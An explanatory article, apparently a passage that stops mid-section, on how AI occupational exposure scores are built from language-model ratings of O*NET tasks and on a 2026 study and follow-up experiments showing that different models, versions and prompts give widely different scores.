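# The 2026 study of how AI models disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI

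## How AI exposure scores for jobs are made

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Economists often produce these scores by asking an AI model to rate the occupation's tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave several models the same tasks and instructions, and the models' average scores differed by a factor of up to 3.6. When they used the different models' scores in studies of employment, the size of the estimated effects changed with the model, and in one case the direction changed too.

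The United States has no detailed measurements of how workers use AI or of firms' role in introducing it, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*. So researchers use exposure scores instead. The scores cost little to produce and cover nearly every occupation, and researchers can attach them to any dataset that lists people's jobs.

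### Splitting jobs into tasks

Most scores start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public database that describes what people do in each occupation in the American economy. The U.S. Department of Labor sponsors it and collects its contents through ongoing surveys of workers and, for some jobs, from occupation experts. Its listed sources now also include employers' job postings, machine learning, and AI paired with subject experts. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, and workers or experts have supplied data for 912 of the occupations.

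Each task statement is a single sentence. The tasks listed for cardiologists include answering patients' questions about their health, calculating valve areas from the speed of blood flow, and conducting exercise tests to monitor the heart under stress. O*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as core if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant to the job and its mean importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. All other tasks are supplemental.

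O*NET also groups most tasks under 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", and many occupations share the same activity. These activities are too coarse for some purposes. Gambling cage workers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but cage workers cash checks for patrons in person, while online merchants e-mail confirmations to customers. A rater who saw only the activity would have to give both jobs the same label.

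### The 2023 rubric

Most AI-rated scores use a rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, worked at the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun on two meanings of GPT, because the authors consider generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to be general-purpose technologies like printing or the steam engine.

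The rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has the most powerful OpenAI language model, a laptop with the usual accessories, and any software or hardware that the task statement mentions, but no other physical tools. The imagined model handles only text, works with up to 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing from the past year unless the user supplies it. Those limits belong to early 2023. The rater then gives each task one of these labels:

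- E0, no exposure: the model would not cut the time for the task by half at equal quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also go here.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- E2, tool-dependent exposure: a chatbot alone might not save that much, but the rater can easily imagine software built on the model that would.

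"Equal quality" means the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues also had a label, E3, for tasks that become faster with a system that can view and create images, but merged it into E2 in all their analyses.

The rubric includes worked examples. It labels adjusting and repairing factory equipment E0 because more than half of the task must be done by hand. It labels applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, a task of computer research scientists, E1 because the model learns theory in training. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position and a model could propose a settlement, but many people would first have to accept the new tool. Prescribing medication is also E2, although a doctor still has to make the final decision.

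Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because annotators could interpret it easily. They also guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the ratings implied, which was a reason to set a high threshold. No workers were timed. Each label is a judgement about a hypothetical worker using a hypothetical tool, which under E2 need not exist yet, so the label depends heavily on how capable the rater thinks the model is and what they think someone could build with it.

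### From labels to scores

Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation. In the table below, E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels. The last column applies each formula to an imaginary occupation with ten equally weighted tasks: three E1, four E2 and three E0.

| Score | Formula | Result for the imaginary occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (α) | E1 | 0.3 |
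| Beta (β) | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Zeta (ζ) | E1 + E2 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

Alpha is the lower bound, since it counts only what a chatbot could do by itself. Zeta is the upper bound and is calculated as if all the imagined software already existed. Beta lies between them. The authors gave E2 tasks half weight in beta because deploying extra tools takes further investment. They meant beta whenever they wrote "exposure" without qualification, and most later researchers have done the same.

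The tasks in a real occupation rarely have equal weight. The authors gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones for many of their results. If the three E1 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other seven were core, beta would fall from 0.5 to about 0.41, even with the same labels.

Disagreement between raters affects the three scores differently. Suppose another rater moves two of the four E2 tasks to E1. Alpha then rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and beta rises to 0.6, while zeta stays at 0.7. If the rater moves those two tasks to E0 instead, alpha does not change, but beta drops to 0.4 and zeta to 0.5. Researchers often count an occupation as highly exposed once its beta score passes 0.5, so the ratings of two tasks out of ten can determine whether this occupation counts.

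People and GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric. The authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity. Contract annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks, mostly without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The authors slightly changed the rubric's wording for GPT-4 to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. The authors regarded neither set of ratings as the truth and presented the human ones as their main results, though the two broadly agreed once averaged by occupation.

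The GPT-4 ratings became a standard input in later work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4-rated beta score as its primary measure and leaves the human ratings out of its comparisons. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced the use of the 2023 scores, which they call a central input to the debate on the future of work, through many later studies, including an analysis of employment, wages and hours in Britain and a Danish study that used the scores to choose which occupations to follow. GPT-4 gave its labels without supporting evidence, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that such labels include no information about why they should still hold as models improve.

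### The headline figures of 2023

Eloundou and colleagues used the beta score to estimate that around 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures spread widely and are still cited, but they describe the technology of early 2023 and the tools that people then expected to follow. The 10% threshold is also low, since an occupation meets it if two tasks in ten are E2 and the rest are E0.

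The result depends heavily on the choice of formula. On the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone. That share rose to up to 49% when the formula fully counted added software, which in many cases nobody had written yet. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 gives similar figures, 1.8% of jobs and just over 46%.

The ranking of occupations looked more intuitive. Survey researchers, writers, and interpreters and translators all had human-rated beta scores above 0.8, while 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks. Exposure tended to rise with wages and with the preparation a job requires. The share of workers with a beta score above 0.5 was zero in the occupations that need the least preparation, 34.5% in those that need two to four years, and about 26% in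 those that need longer.

### What "exposed" covers

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact and did not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. If a task takes half the time, an employer may need fewer people, or the same people may get twice as much done, and the rubric doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that employment can even grow if lower prices bring in enough new customers. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers but lowers wages, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse.

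Even specialists sometimes confuse exposure with automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the 2023 rubric among measures of AI's potential to replace human labour, and Steele and Cruz summarise its result as the share of tasks that a language model can fully automate. Neither description fits, because the rubric counts a task as exposed if a language model can halve the time it takes, even if a doctor must still sign every prescription. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, cautioned in 2026 against reading exposure indicators, on their own, as predictions of job losses. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and her co-authors similarly complain that public discussion combines several questions into one indicator, including whether AI can partly automate some tasks, whether productivity will rise and whether jobs will disappear.

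### Other families of score

Some exposure scores are based on abilities instead of tasks. The best known is the AI Occupational Exposure measure, or AIOE, which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021 in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. It starts from expert assessments of progress in particular uses of AI, such as image recognition. Crowd workers then judged how closely each use relates to the human abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for each job, weighting each ability by its importance in that job. They later adapted the measure to chatbots in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), which found legal services and the securities business among the most exposed industries.

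The economist Michael Webb based his exposure scores on patents. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe his method, he searched for patents with terms such as "neural network", took verb-noun pairs from their titles ("diagnose, disease"), and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task statements. More overlap meant a higher exposure score. This ties the score to what inventors have tried to build, but a keyword search can miss relevant patents, and the word pairs leave out context.

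Chat-log measures, the newest family, come from records of what people ask an AI service to do. Massenkoff and McCrory built one in 2026 from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In Steele and Cruz's account, a task scores zero if it makes up less than 0.0025% of Claude's traffic, or if its beta value in the 2023 ratings is below 0.5, which rules out about 44% of all tasks. Every other task gets 0.5 plus half the share of its conversations in which Claude does the work rather than assisting with it. If Claude does the work in half of a task's conversations, the task scores 0.75. The occupation scores averaged 0.08, and the highest was 0.73.

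So this measure of observed use still depends on the 2023 ratings, and changing the rater there would also affect it. Chat logs are also limited because the people who use a given service are not a representative sample of the workforce, as Yin and Ogut (2026) emphasise in *Who Uses AI?*. Low use does not prove low capability either, because workers may not be doing all they could with AI. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) makes this distinction, and the gap can be wide in sectors where organisations adopt new tools slowly.

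Scores from different families can disagree about whole classes of jobs. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), an ILO brief, contrasts older measures of computerisation and automation, which pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, with recent ones that give the highest scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. Eloundou and colleagues found that the AIOE mostly had no clear relation to their own scores once they accounted for other earlier measures. Economists knew about this problem before chatbots arrived. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their co-authors used three scores side by side in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of hiring by firms that adopt AI, and each score was based on different assumptions about what AI can do.

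### Levels, ranks and employment studies

Two raters can disagree about how high the scores are, about the order of the occupations, or about both. The level is the score itself, and the rank is the occupation's place in the order. The scores in this table are invented:

| Occupation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Accountants | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
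| Roofers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nurses | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Occupations above 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Rater B gives each occupation half of A's score, so the average halves and no occupation counts as highly exposed, but the ranking stays the same. Rater C matches A's average and number of highly exposed occupations, but ranks accountants above translators and nurses above roofers.

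A rank correlation is a single number that measures how closely two raters' rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The usual formula, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of occupations and d is the difference between an occupation's two ranks. It gives 1 for A and B. For A and C, every occupation's ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and the result is 0.6.

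The use of the scores determines which kind of disagreement does harm. Anyone claiming that some percentage of jobs is highly exposed needs correct levels, but an agency that wants to offer training in the ten most exposed occupations needs only the ranks. Many statistical studies need more than the ranks but less than the exact levels, because researchers first standardise the scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Standardising removes the whole difference between A and B but leaves the difference between A and C.

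Studies of employment often use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers pick a date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compare how outcomes changed afterward in more and less exposed occupations. For example, if employment over the next two years falls by 1% in the more exposed half of occupations and grows by 3% in the less exposed half, the estimate is −4 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both halves equally, such as a general slowdown.

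The method works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Remote work is one reason to doubt that. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Lambert and Schindler, who found a correlation of 0.7 between a job's suitability for remote work and its exposure to generative AI. Lambert and Schindler concluded that remote work explains the fall in entry-level employment better than AI does. A comparison by AI exposure alone would attribute that fall to AI.

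The exposure score determines which occupations count as "more exposed". Some researchers split the occupations into groups, as in the example. Others keep the full range of scores and estimate a coefficient, the change in employment associated with one additional unit of exposure. If a rater halves every score, a split at the median stays the same, but the coefficient doubles even though employment hasn't changed. If a rater changes the order of the occupations, some switch groups and the coefficient can rise or fall, and rescaling the scores won't restore the old result.

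## The 2026 study: the same tasks scored by four AI models

In a working paper released in April 2026, Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of rater affects the scores. They kept the tasks, rubric and calculations the same and changed only the AI model. According to Northwestern University, Yin, a labour economist, had noticed that the scores were unstable while helping workforce agencies in Maine and Virginia design programmes for a changing labour market, especially for workers with disabilities.

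### One rubric, four raters

The three new raters were GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 from Google DeepMind and Claude 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model labelled O*NET's task statements using the 2023 rubric, and the researchers converted every model's labels into occupation scores the same way. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) that the statements came from O*NET 30.0, in which they count 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations. The study covered 705 occupations, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. That number is probably smaller because employment statistics use broader codes, which merge some of O*NET's occupations.

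The fourth set of scores is GPT-4's original 2023 ratings for Eloundou and colleagues. This is why Yin and her co-authors mention three frontier models in their abstract, while Northwestern University and the Financial Times count four.

GPT-4's scores are slightly less comparable than the rest. Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted the rubric's wording to bring GPT-4's labels closer to human ones, but the wording could not be adjusted for each new model in an experiment with a fixed rubric. GPT-4 also rated an older release of O*NET. Comparing GPT-5, Gemini and Claude with one another is therefore the cleanest way to test the effect of changing the rater. The comparison with GPT-4 is more practical, because it shows how far the standard scores would move if someone produced them again with a model from 2025.

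Two of these models can disagree for several reasons. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are different generations from the same company. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 are closer in age, but each comes from a different company. They may also differ in size, since "Gemini 2.5" and "Claude 4.5" each name a family of larger and smaller models. A model can also label the same task differently when asked twice, so part of the disagreement could be run-to-run variation. Later experiments measured some of these sources of variation separately.

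### The 14% to 51% range

The average exposure score was 14% with the lowest-scoring model and 51% with the highest. The Financial Times identifies the lowest-scoring model as Gemini and the highest as Claude.

Accounts of the study conflict on what these two percentages measure. Northwestern University's article describes them as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin herself describes them as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an IZA World of Labor opinion piece. The Financial Times also treats them as a share of jobs at risk. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give them as mean exposure, from 0.14 to 0.51.

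The figures 0.14 and 0.51 refer to mean exposure. Yin and colleagues report a 3.6-fold divergence "in mean exposure" in their abstract, and 0.51 divided by 0.14 is 3.6. The share of highly exposed occupations has a different range, which Yin gave to Northwestern University as 3% to 51%, a 17-fold difference. The two ranges may have been mixed up because both end at 51%.

Yin's phrase "direct exposure" also suggests that the researchers used alpha, which counts only E1 tasks, rather than the more common beta. The low end of the results fits alpha too, since the 2023 human ratings put far fewer workers above 0.5 under alpha than under beta. This evidence is circumstantial, but the formula affects how to read the result. Under alpha, an average of 0.51 means that the model labelled about half of the average occupation's tasks E1, whereas under beta, labelling every task E2 would give about the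 same average.

Yin called the occupations in the 3% and 51% groups "seriously threatened", although a high exposure score alone does not predict job losses.

### How a cut-off widens the gap

The share of highly exposed occupations varied much more than the average score did because the share depends on a cut-off. For example, in the invented scores below, Rater B scores each of ten occupations exactly 0.10 higher than Rater A does.

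| Rater | Scores of the ten occupations | Average | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21, 0.31, 0.35, 0.37, 0.39, 0.41, 0.43, 0.47, 0.49, 0.57 | 0.40 | 10% |
| B | 0.31, 0.41, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53, 0.57, 0.59, 0.67 | 0.50 | 50% |

B's average score is only a quarter higher than A's, but five times as many occupations count as highly exposed with B's scores. The order of the occupations and the distances between them are the same in both sets of scores. If B added 0.14 to A's scores instead of 0.10, the share of highly exposed occupations would reach 70%.

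The size of the jump depends on how many occupations lie just below the cut-off. In this example the scores bunch between 0.35 and 0.49, so a small increase moves many of them past 0.5. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding 0.10 would move only about a tenth of the occupations past it. Real scores can bunch even more tightly than these invented ones. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a British study, average exposure ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46 across raters, but the share of jobs above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

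In Yin and colleagues' study, the models' average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold, and the cut-off for high exposure widened that gap to 17-fold. A claim that half of all occupations are highly exposed therefore depends even more on the choice of model than a claim about average exposure.

### Agreement on individual tasks

Disagreements on individual tasks can cancel out in an average, so comparing the labels task by task also helps. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that any two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks, depending on the pair. ChatGPT and Gemini were the closest pair and differed about 25% of the time, according to Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, so the pair with 57% agreement must include Claude.

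Raw percentages like these make agreement look better than it is, because two raters will sometimes choose the same label by chance. Suppose each rater randomly labels 60% of tasks E0, 20% E1 and 20% E2. Both will choose E0 for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of tasks, E1 for 4% and E2 for 4%, so they will agree on 44% of tasks by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

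κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 44%, as in the example, an observed agreement of 57% gives a kappa of (0.57 − 0.44) / 0.56, or about 0.23. An observed agreement of 73% gives about 0.52. But if both raters put 80% of tasks in E0 and 10% in each of the other groups, chance agreement rises to 66%, and 57% would be worse than chance. Judging how good 57% is therefore requires knowing how often each model used each label.

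Basic kappa also treats all disagreements alike. A disagreement between E0 and E1 counts the same as one between E1 and E2, although the first changes a task's beta score twice as much. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for labels that are close.

The gap in averages limits how closely the labels could have matched. Relabelling one task changes its contribution to alpha or beta by at most 1. For Gemini to average 0.14 and Claude 0.51, a gap of 0.37, the two models must have labelled at least 37% of tasks differently. Their agreement therefore could not have exceeded about 63%, a limit that is approximate because occupations have different numbers of tasks. If the 57% agreement is between Claude and Gemini, which seems likely, most of their disagreement follows directly from one model giving higher scores than the other. In that case, the low agreement largely reflects the gap in averages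 and is not an independent sign of trouble.

### The labels behind the disagreement

A later paper shows where the labels differ. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, analysed ratings by the same four models under the same rubric. They used the Dawid–Skene method, which was designed for cases where several raters label the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It works in a loop:

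1. Make a first guess at each task's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Measure how often each rater departs from those labels, and in which direction.
3. Estimate the true labels again, taking each rater's habits into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The table combines the habits that Ogut and Yin found with the averages from the original study.

| Rater | Average exposure | Labelling habit |
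|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About half of GPT-5's | Best at recognising E2 tasks, with 84% labelled correctly |
| GPT-5 | About twice GPT-4's | Most balanced across the three labels |
| Gemini 2.5 | 14% | Labels 35% of E2 tasks E0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 51% | Labels most E2 tasks E1 |

Most of the disagreement is over E2, the tool-dependent tasks. Gemini recognised 99% of the E0 tasks and Claude 99% of the E1 tasks, but they reclassified E2 tasks in opposite directions.

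The effect on an occupation's score depends on the formula. Claude tends to move E2 tasks to E1, which raises alpha twice as much as beta. Gemini tends to move some of them to E0, which lowers beta but leaves alpha unchanged.

In these results, a "correct" label is one that matches the true label as inferred by the Dawid–Skene method from the four models' own labels. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If all four models make the same mistake, the method treats it as the truth. It can also count an accurate label as an error. In 2023 a user needed extra software to work with a document of more than 2,000 words, but a 2025 chatbot can read one directly. A model that labels such a task E1 may therefore be describing the newer technology accurately, but the method would still count the label as an error if the other three models chose E2.

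### Occupations that divided the models

The differences were large for some jobs. GPT-4's original ratings made economists 10% exposed, according to the Financial Times. GPT-5 put them at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. Economists would therefore be above a cut-off of 0.5 with GPT-5 and Claude, but below it with GPT-4.

Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. The models disagreed similarly about advertising managers and chief executives. The Financial Times reports that Claude also rated factory-floor supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as barely exposed. Business Today reports that the models generally differed most on supervisory and managerial jobs and on jobs that mix mental and physical work.

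The rubric makes these jobs hard to label. It puts tasks that need a high degree of human interaction in E0, but one of its worked examples puts contract negotiation, which is also a form of human interaction, in E2. A rater could defend any of three labels for a supervisor who assigns work to a team: E0 because the supervisor has to deal with people, E1 because a chatbot can already draft the assignments, or E2 because scheduling software built on a language model might do most of the work. Mixed jobs are hard to label for a related reason, because the rater must guess how much of the time spent on a task is physical work.

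The models agree much more about manual work than about white-collar jobs, where the Financial Times reported the widest gaps. When Ogut and Yin combined four models' ratings with the older AIOE scores, the 15 least exposed occupations all involved physical labour, and the 15 most exposed were professional or clerical.

It is less clear how well the models agree on the order of all the occupations. Yin told Northwestern University that the models' "rankings barely correlate with each other". In her later paper with Ogut, however, any two models' occupation scores have a correlation between 0.88 and 0.93. Her earlier remark may concern a different formula or only the occupations near the top.

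Two models' scores can correlate highly across all occupations even if the models disagree sharply about accountants or chief executives. Much of the variation in scores is between office work and manual work, so any two models that give lawyers high scores and roofers low ones will correlate well. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink saw a similar effect when they compared the 2023 scores with their own index, which rates how easily AI could learn each task through trial and error. The two indices correlated strongly overall but differed much more once the researchers excluded physical tasks. The comparisons that someone choosing between two office careers relies on are therefore the ones where agreement is weakest.

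### Why the models disagreed

Yin and her co-authors offer several explanations. The most general is that AI models are not "interchangeable measurement devices", because companies train them on different data, design them with different objectives and keep updating them. This is true, but it would fit almost any pattern of disagreement. It does not predict that Claude would give higher scores than Gemini, or that the two models would differ more about managers than about roofers.

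Newer models may give higher scores because they know more about what AI can do. GPT-5 rated tasks and jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. According to the Financial Times, Yin attributes part of the increase to information about newer AI abilities that was not in GPT-4's training data. If so, the higher scores could be an improvement, since they would describe better technology. However, GPT-4's scores are still the closest match to measured AI use.

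Gemini 2.5 is also much newer than GPT-4, but its average was the lowest of the four. Knowledge of recent AI may help explain why GPT-5's scores are higher than GPT-4's, but it cannot explain why two models from the same period gave averages of 14% and 51%.

The rubric is also out of date. Raters using it must imagine the most powerful OpenAI model, but also treat that model as limited to text and 2,000 words. One model could fit both descriptions in early 2023, but none could by 2025, so a new rater had to favour one instruction over the other. A rater that applied the old limits would give lower scores than one that assumed current technology, even if both had the same information about AI.

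The economists also suspect that early adopters influence the ratings. BB.LV's *Which profession is threatened by AI?* (2026), another account of the Wall Street Journal report, describes how financial analysts and other early adopters use AI heavily and so generate data about AI in their work. Later models trained on that data connect those occupations more closely with AI and rate them as more exposed.

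This is plausible but hard to confirm from the scores alone. An occupation's score could rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5 because its workers wrote more about using AI or because AI became better at the work, and both are likely to happen in the same occupations. The distinction matters for research because a rating that is too high specifically where workers adopted AI early contains non-classical measurement error, meaning error that is related to other features of the occupation rather than random. Yin and colleagues formalise this kind of error.

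The last explanation is that the models interpret the question differently. Yin suggests in her IZA World of Labor piece that the disagreement may reveal "genuine uncertainty" about what exposure means. The rubric's time threshold narrows the meaning, but raters still have to use judgement to choose between labels, especially with E2.

The evidence fits this explanation better than the others. Claude and Gemini differ most on tasks where the rubric is vague, and hardly differ on tasks that clearly require manual work. Claude's ratings imply that AI tools can manage and supervise people in a wide range of jobs, which the Financial Times calls "not on its face preposterous". Gemini's ratings imply the opposite. Two raters with the same knowledge of AI could disagree like this if one saw supervision as mostly paperwork and the other as mostly human contact.

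If vague instructions are a large part of the problem, raters should agree more when they use a more detailed rubric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink wrote one in which the rater first decides whether a task needs a physical body and then gives eight separate scores. The resulting occupation scores from their main model correlated at about 0.97 with those from each of two other models. But their models were also newer and their rubric measures something different, so the better agreement may not come from the extra detail alone.

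## Repeat experiments with other models, versions and prompts

Yin and colleagues changed only the model that rated the jobs, so their study cannot show how much scores would change with a new version of the same model, a reworded prompt or a different threshold. Other researchers have varied all of these. In most of their experiments, models agree more on how jobs rank by exposure than on how exposed each job is, although some of that agreement arises because desk work is easy to tell apart from manual work.

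### Nine models rate British jobs

The broadest of these experiments is *Nine Raters, One Index*, by Golo Henseke of University College London and five co-authors. It first appeared in 2025, and the researchers later added models from 2026. They started with 44 general work activities from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, such as writing long documents, persuading people and carrying heavy objects. Selling means something different to a software developer than to a plumber, so they paired each activity with each of 25 broad occupation groups. Nine models rated all 1,100 pairs: three Gemini models from Google, five GPT models from OpenAI, and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

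Henseke and colleagues changed the 2023 rubric to count an activity as exposed if AI cuts the time it takes by at least 25%, instead of 50%. They also asked the model for the probability of each label instead of a single label. If a model gives an activity a 20% chance of being E0, 50% of being E1 and 30% of being E2, the activity scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

Close calls matter less when raters give probabilities. Under the 2023 rubric, a rater who is torn between E1 and E2 has to choose one, and a slight change of mind moves the task's score from 1 to 0.5. If the rater can instead answer 55% E1 and 45% E2, reversing those figures only moves the score from 0.775 to 0.725.

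The researchers scored each worker in the survey by weighting the activities according to how important the worker said they were. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different scores.

The rank correlation between any two models' ratings of the 1,100 pairs was between 0.74 and 0.92, with a median of 0.81. The models agreed far less on how high the ratings should be. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

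Every model ranked physical strength and physical stamina as the bottom two of the 44 activities. Elementary construction, process plant and storage jobs had the lowest average ranks among 78 occupations, and every model ranked them all in the bottom eight. The models agreed less about the top occupations. Media professionals ranked third on average, but their rank ranged from 1st to 15th depending on the model, partly because the survey included only 34 of them.

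### Seeds, wording, versions and vendors

Henseke and colleagues also measured how much each part of the rating process contributes to the disagreement. They changed one part at a time and calculated how reliably a single rating reproduced the order of the 1,100 pairs. A reliability of 1 would mean that the difference between two sets of ratings is the same for every pair.

| What changed | Reliability of a single rating |
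|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Vendor | 0.756 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

The random seed sets the chance element in a model's answers, so changing it is like asking the same question again. Changing the seed made little difference here, but chance can matter more in other rating tasks. According to the paper, Skills England, a British government agency, got significantly different scores from repeated runs of the same prompts when it built a national skills classification, and had to revise its scoring procedure.

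Changing the model version had a larger effect. Moving between Google's three generations of Gemini changed the ranking of jobs about as much as switching to another company's model, while OpenAI's five versions gave more consistent rankings. A researcher who compares one current model from each company would therefore miss a large source of variation.

About three-quarters of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the activity-occupation pairs, and one quarter from differences between the models. Of that quarter, 28% came from some models or companies giving higher scores overall, and 72% from how particular models rated particular pairs. Correcting for each model's overall tendency to score high or low would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

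Averaging removes more of it. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k equally reliable raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.75 and nine raters, the formula gives 6.75 / 7, or 0.96. Three raters would already give 0.90. But the formula covers only errors that differ between models. If all nine overrate the same activity, the average overrates it too, and this shared error doesn't lower the reliability figure.

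### Which changes to the prompt matter

The prompt variants in the table above only simplified the wording, used fewer worked examples, or removed the reminder of the software that workers already use. Replacing the whole rubric had a much larger effect. When Henseke and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original 2023 rubric, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with its ratings under the new rubric, which is lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Part of the drop occurs because the 2023 rubric allows only three scores and so produces many ties.

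The average also rose, from 0.38 to 0.54, which is higher than any of the nine models' averages under the new rubric. In Yin and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 had the lowest average, 0.14, with the same 2023 rubric. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British activities are much broader than O\*NET's tasks and Yin and colleagues probably counted only E1 tasks. Still, the contrast makes it hard to say that Gemini 2.5 generally gives low scores.

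Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, tested prompts more systematically before rating jobs in the British civil service. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score 5,623 tasks from 500 job adverts on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated this with eleven versions of the prompt. They also reran the unchanged prompt to see how much the scores varied by chance.

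Removing the numeric bands that divided the prompt's scale had the largest effect. It shifted the distribution of scores 27 times as far as rerunning the same prompt did, and lowered scores by 13% on average. Removing the instruction to reason before scoring had 12 times the effect of a rerun, and removing the rubric had 9.5 times. Other changes, such as giving the model a persona or dropping the descriptions of the bands, had little effect, with 92% to 95% of scores staying within 0.1 of the original, compared with 95% after a rerun. The bands, the reasoning step and the rubric therefore need the most care, and a paper that does not report them is hard to replicate.

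A smaller experiment shows that reframing the question can change the rankings. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) asked how much AI could help with a task, then reframed the question in three ways. Asking about productivity gains gave a rank correlation of 0.77 with the original scores, but asking how the value of the work would change gave only 0.45. He concludes that the rankings are robust to the wording, but he attributes 22% of the variation in scores to the prompt and only 14% to the tasks.

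Espinal Maya also compared models and found a correlation of 0.76 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 across 3,666 tasks. On a subset of 114 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had correlations of 0.41 with Haiku and 0.31 with Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini is older and less capable than the two Claude models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the company from those of age and size. The sample of 114 tasks is also small. The results are therefore weak evidence against the British finding that versions of the same model differ as much as models from different vendors.

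### Old and new versions in the civil service

Ledingham and colleagues used their final prompt on a much larger scale. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 civil service job adverts published between 2018 and 2026, and had eight models from eight companies score each one. Their definition of exposure differs from the 2023 rubric's because it is the share of a task's content that current AI systems could perform, regardless of the time saved.

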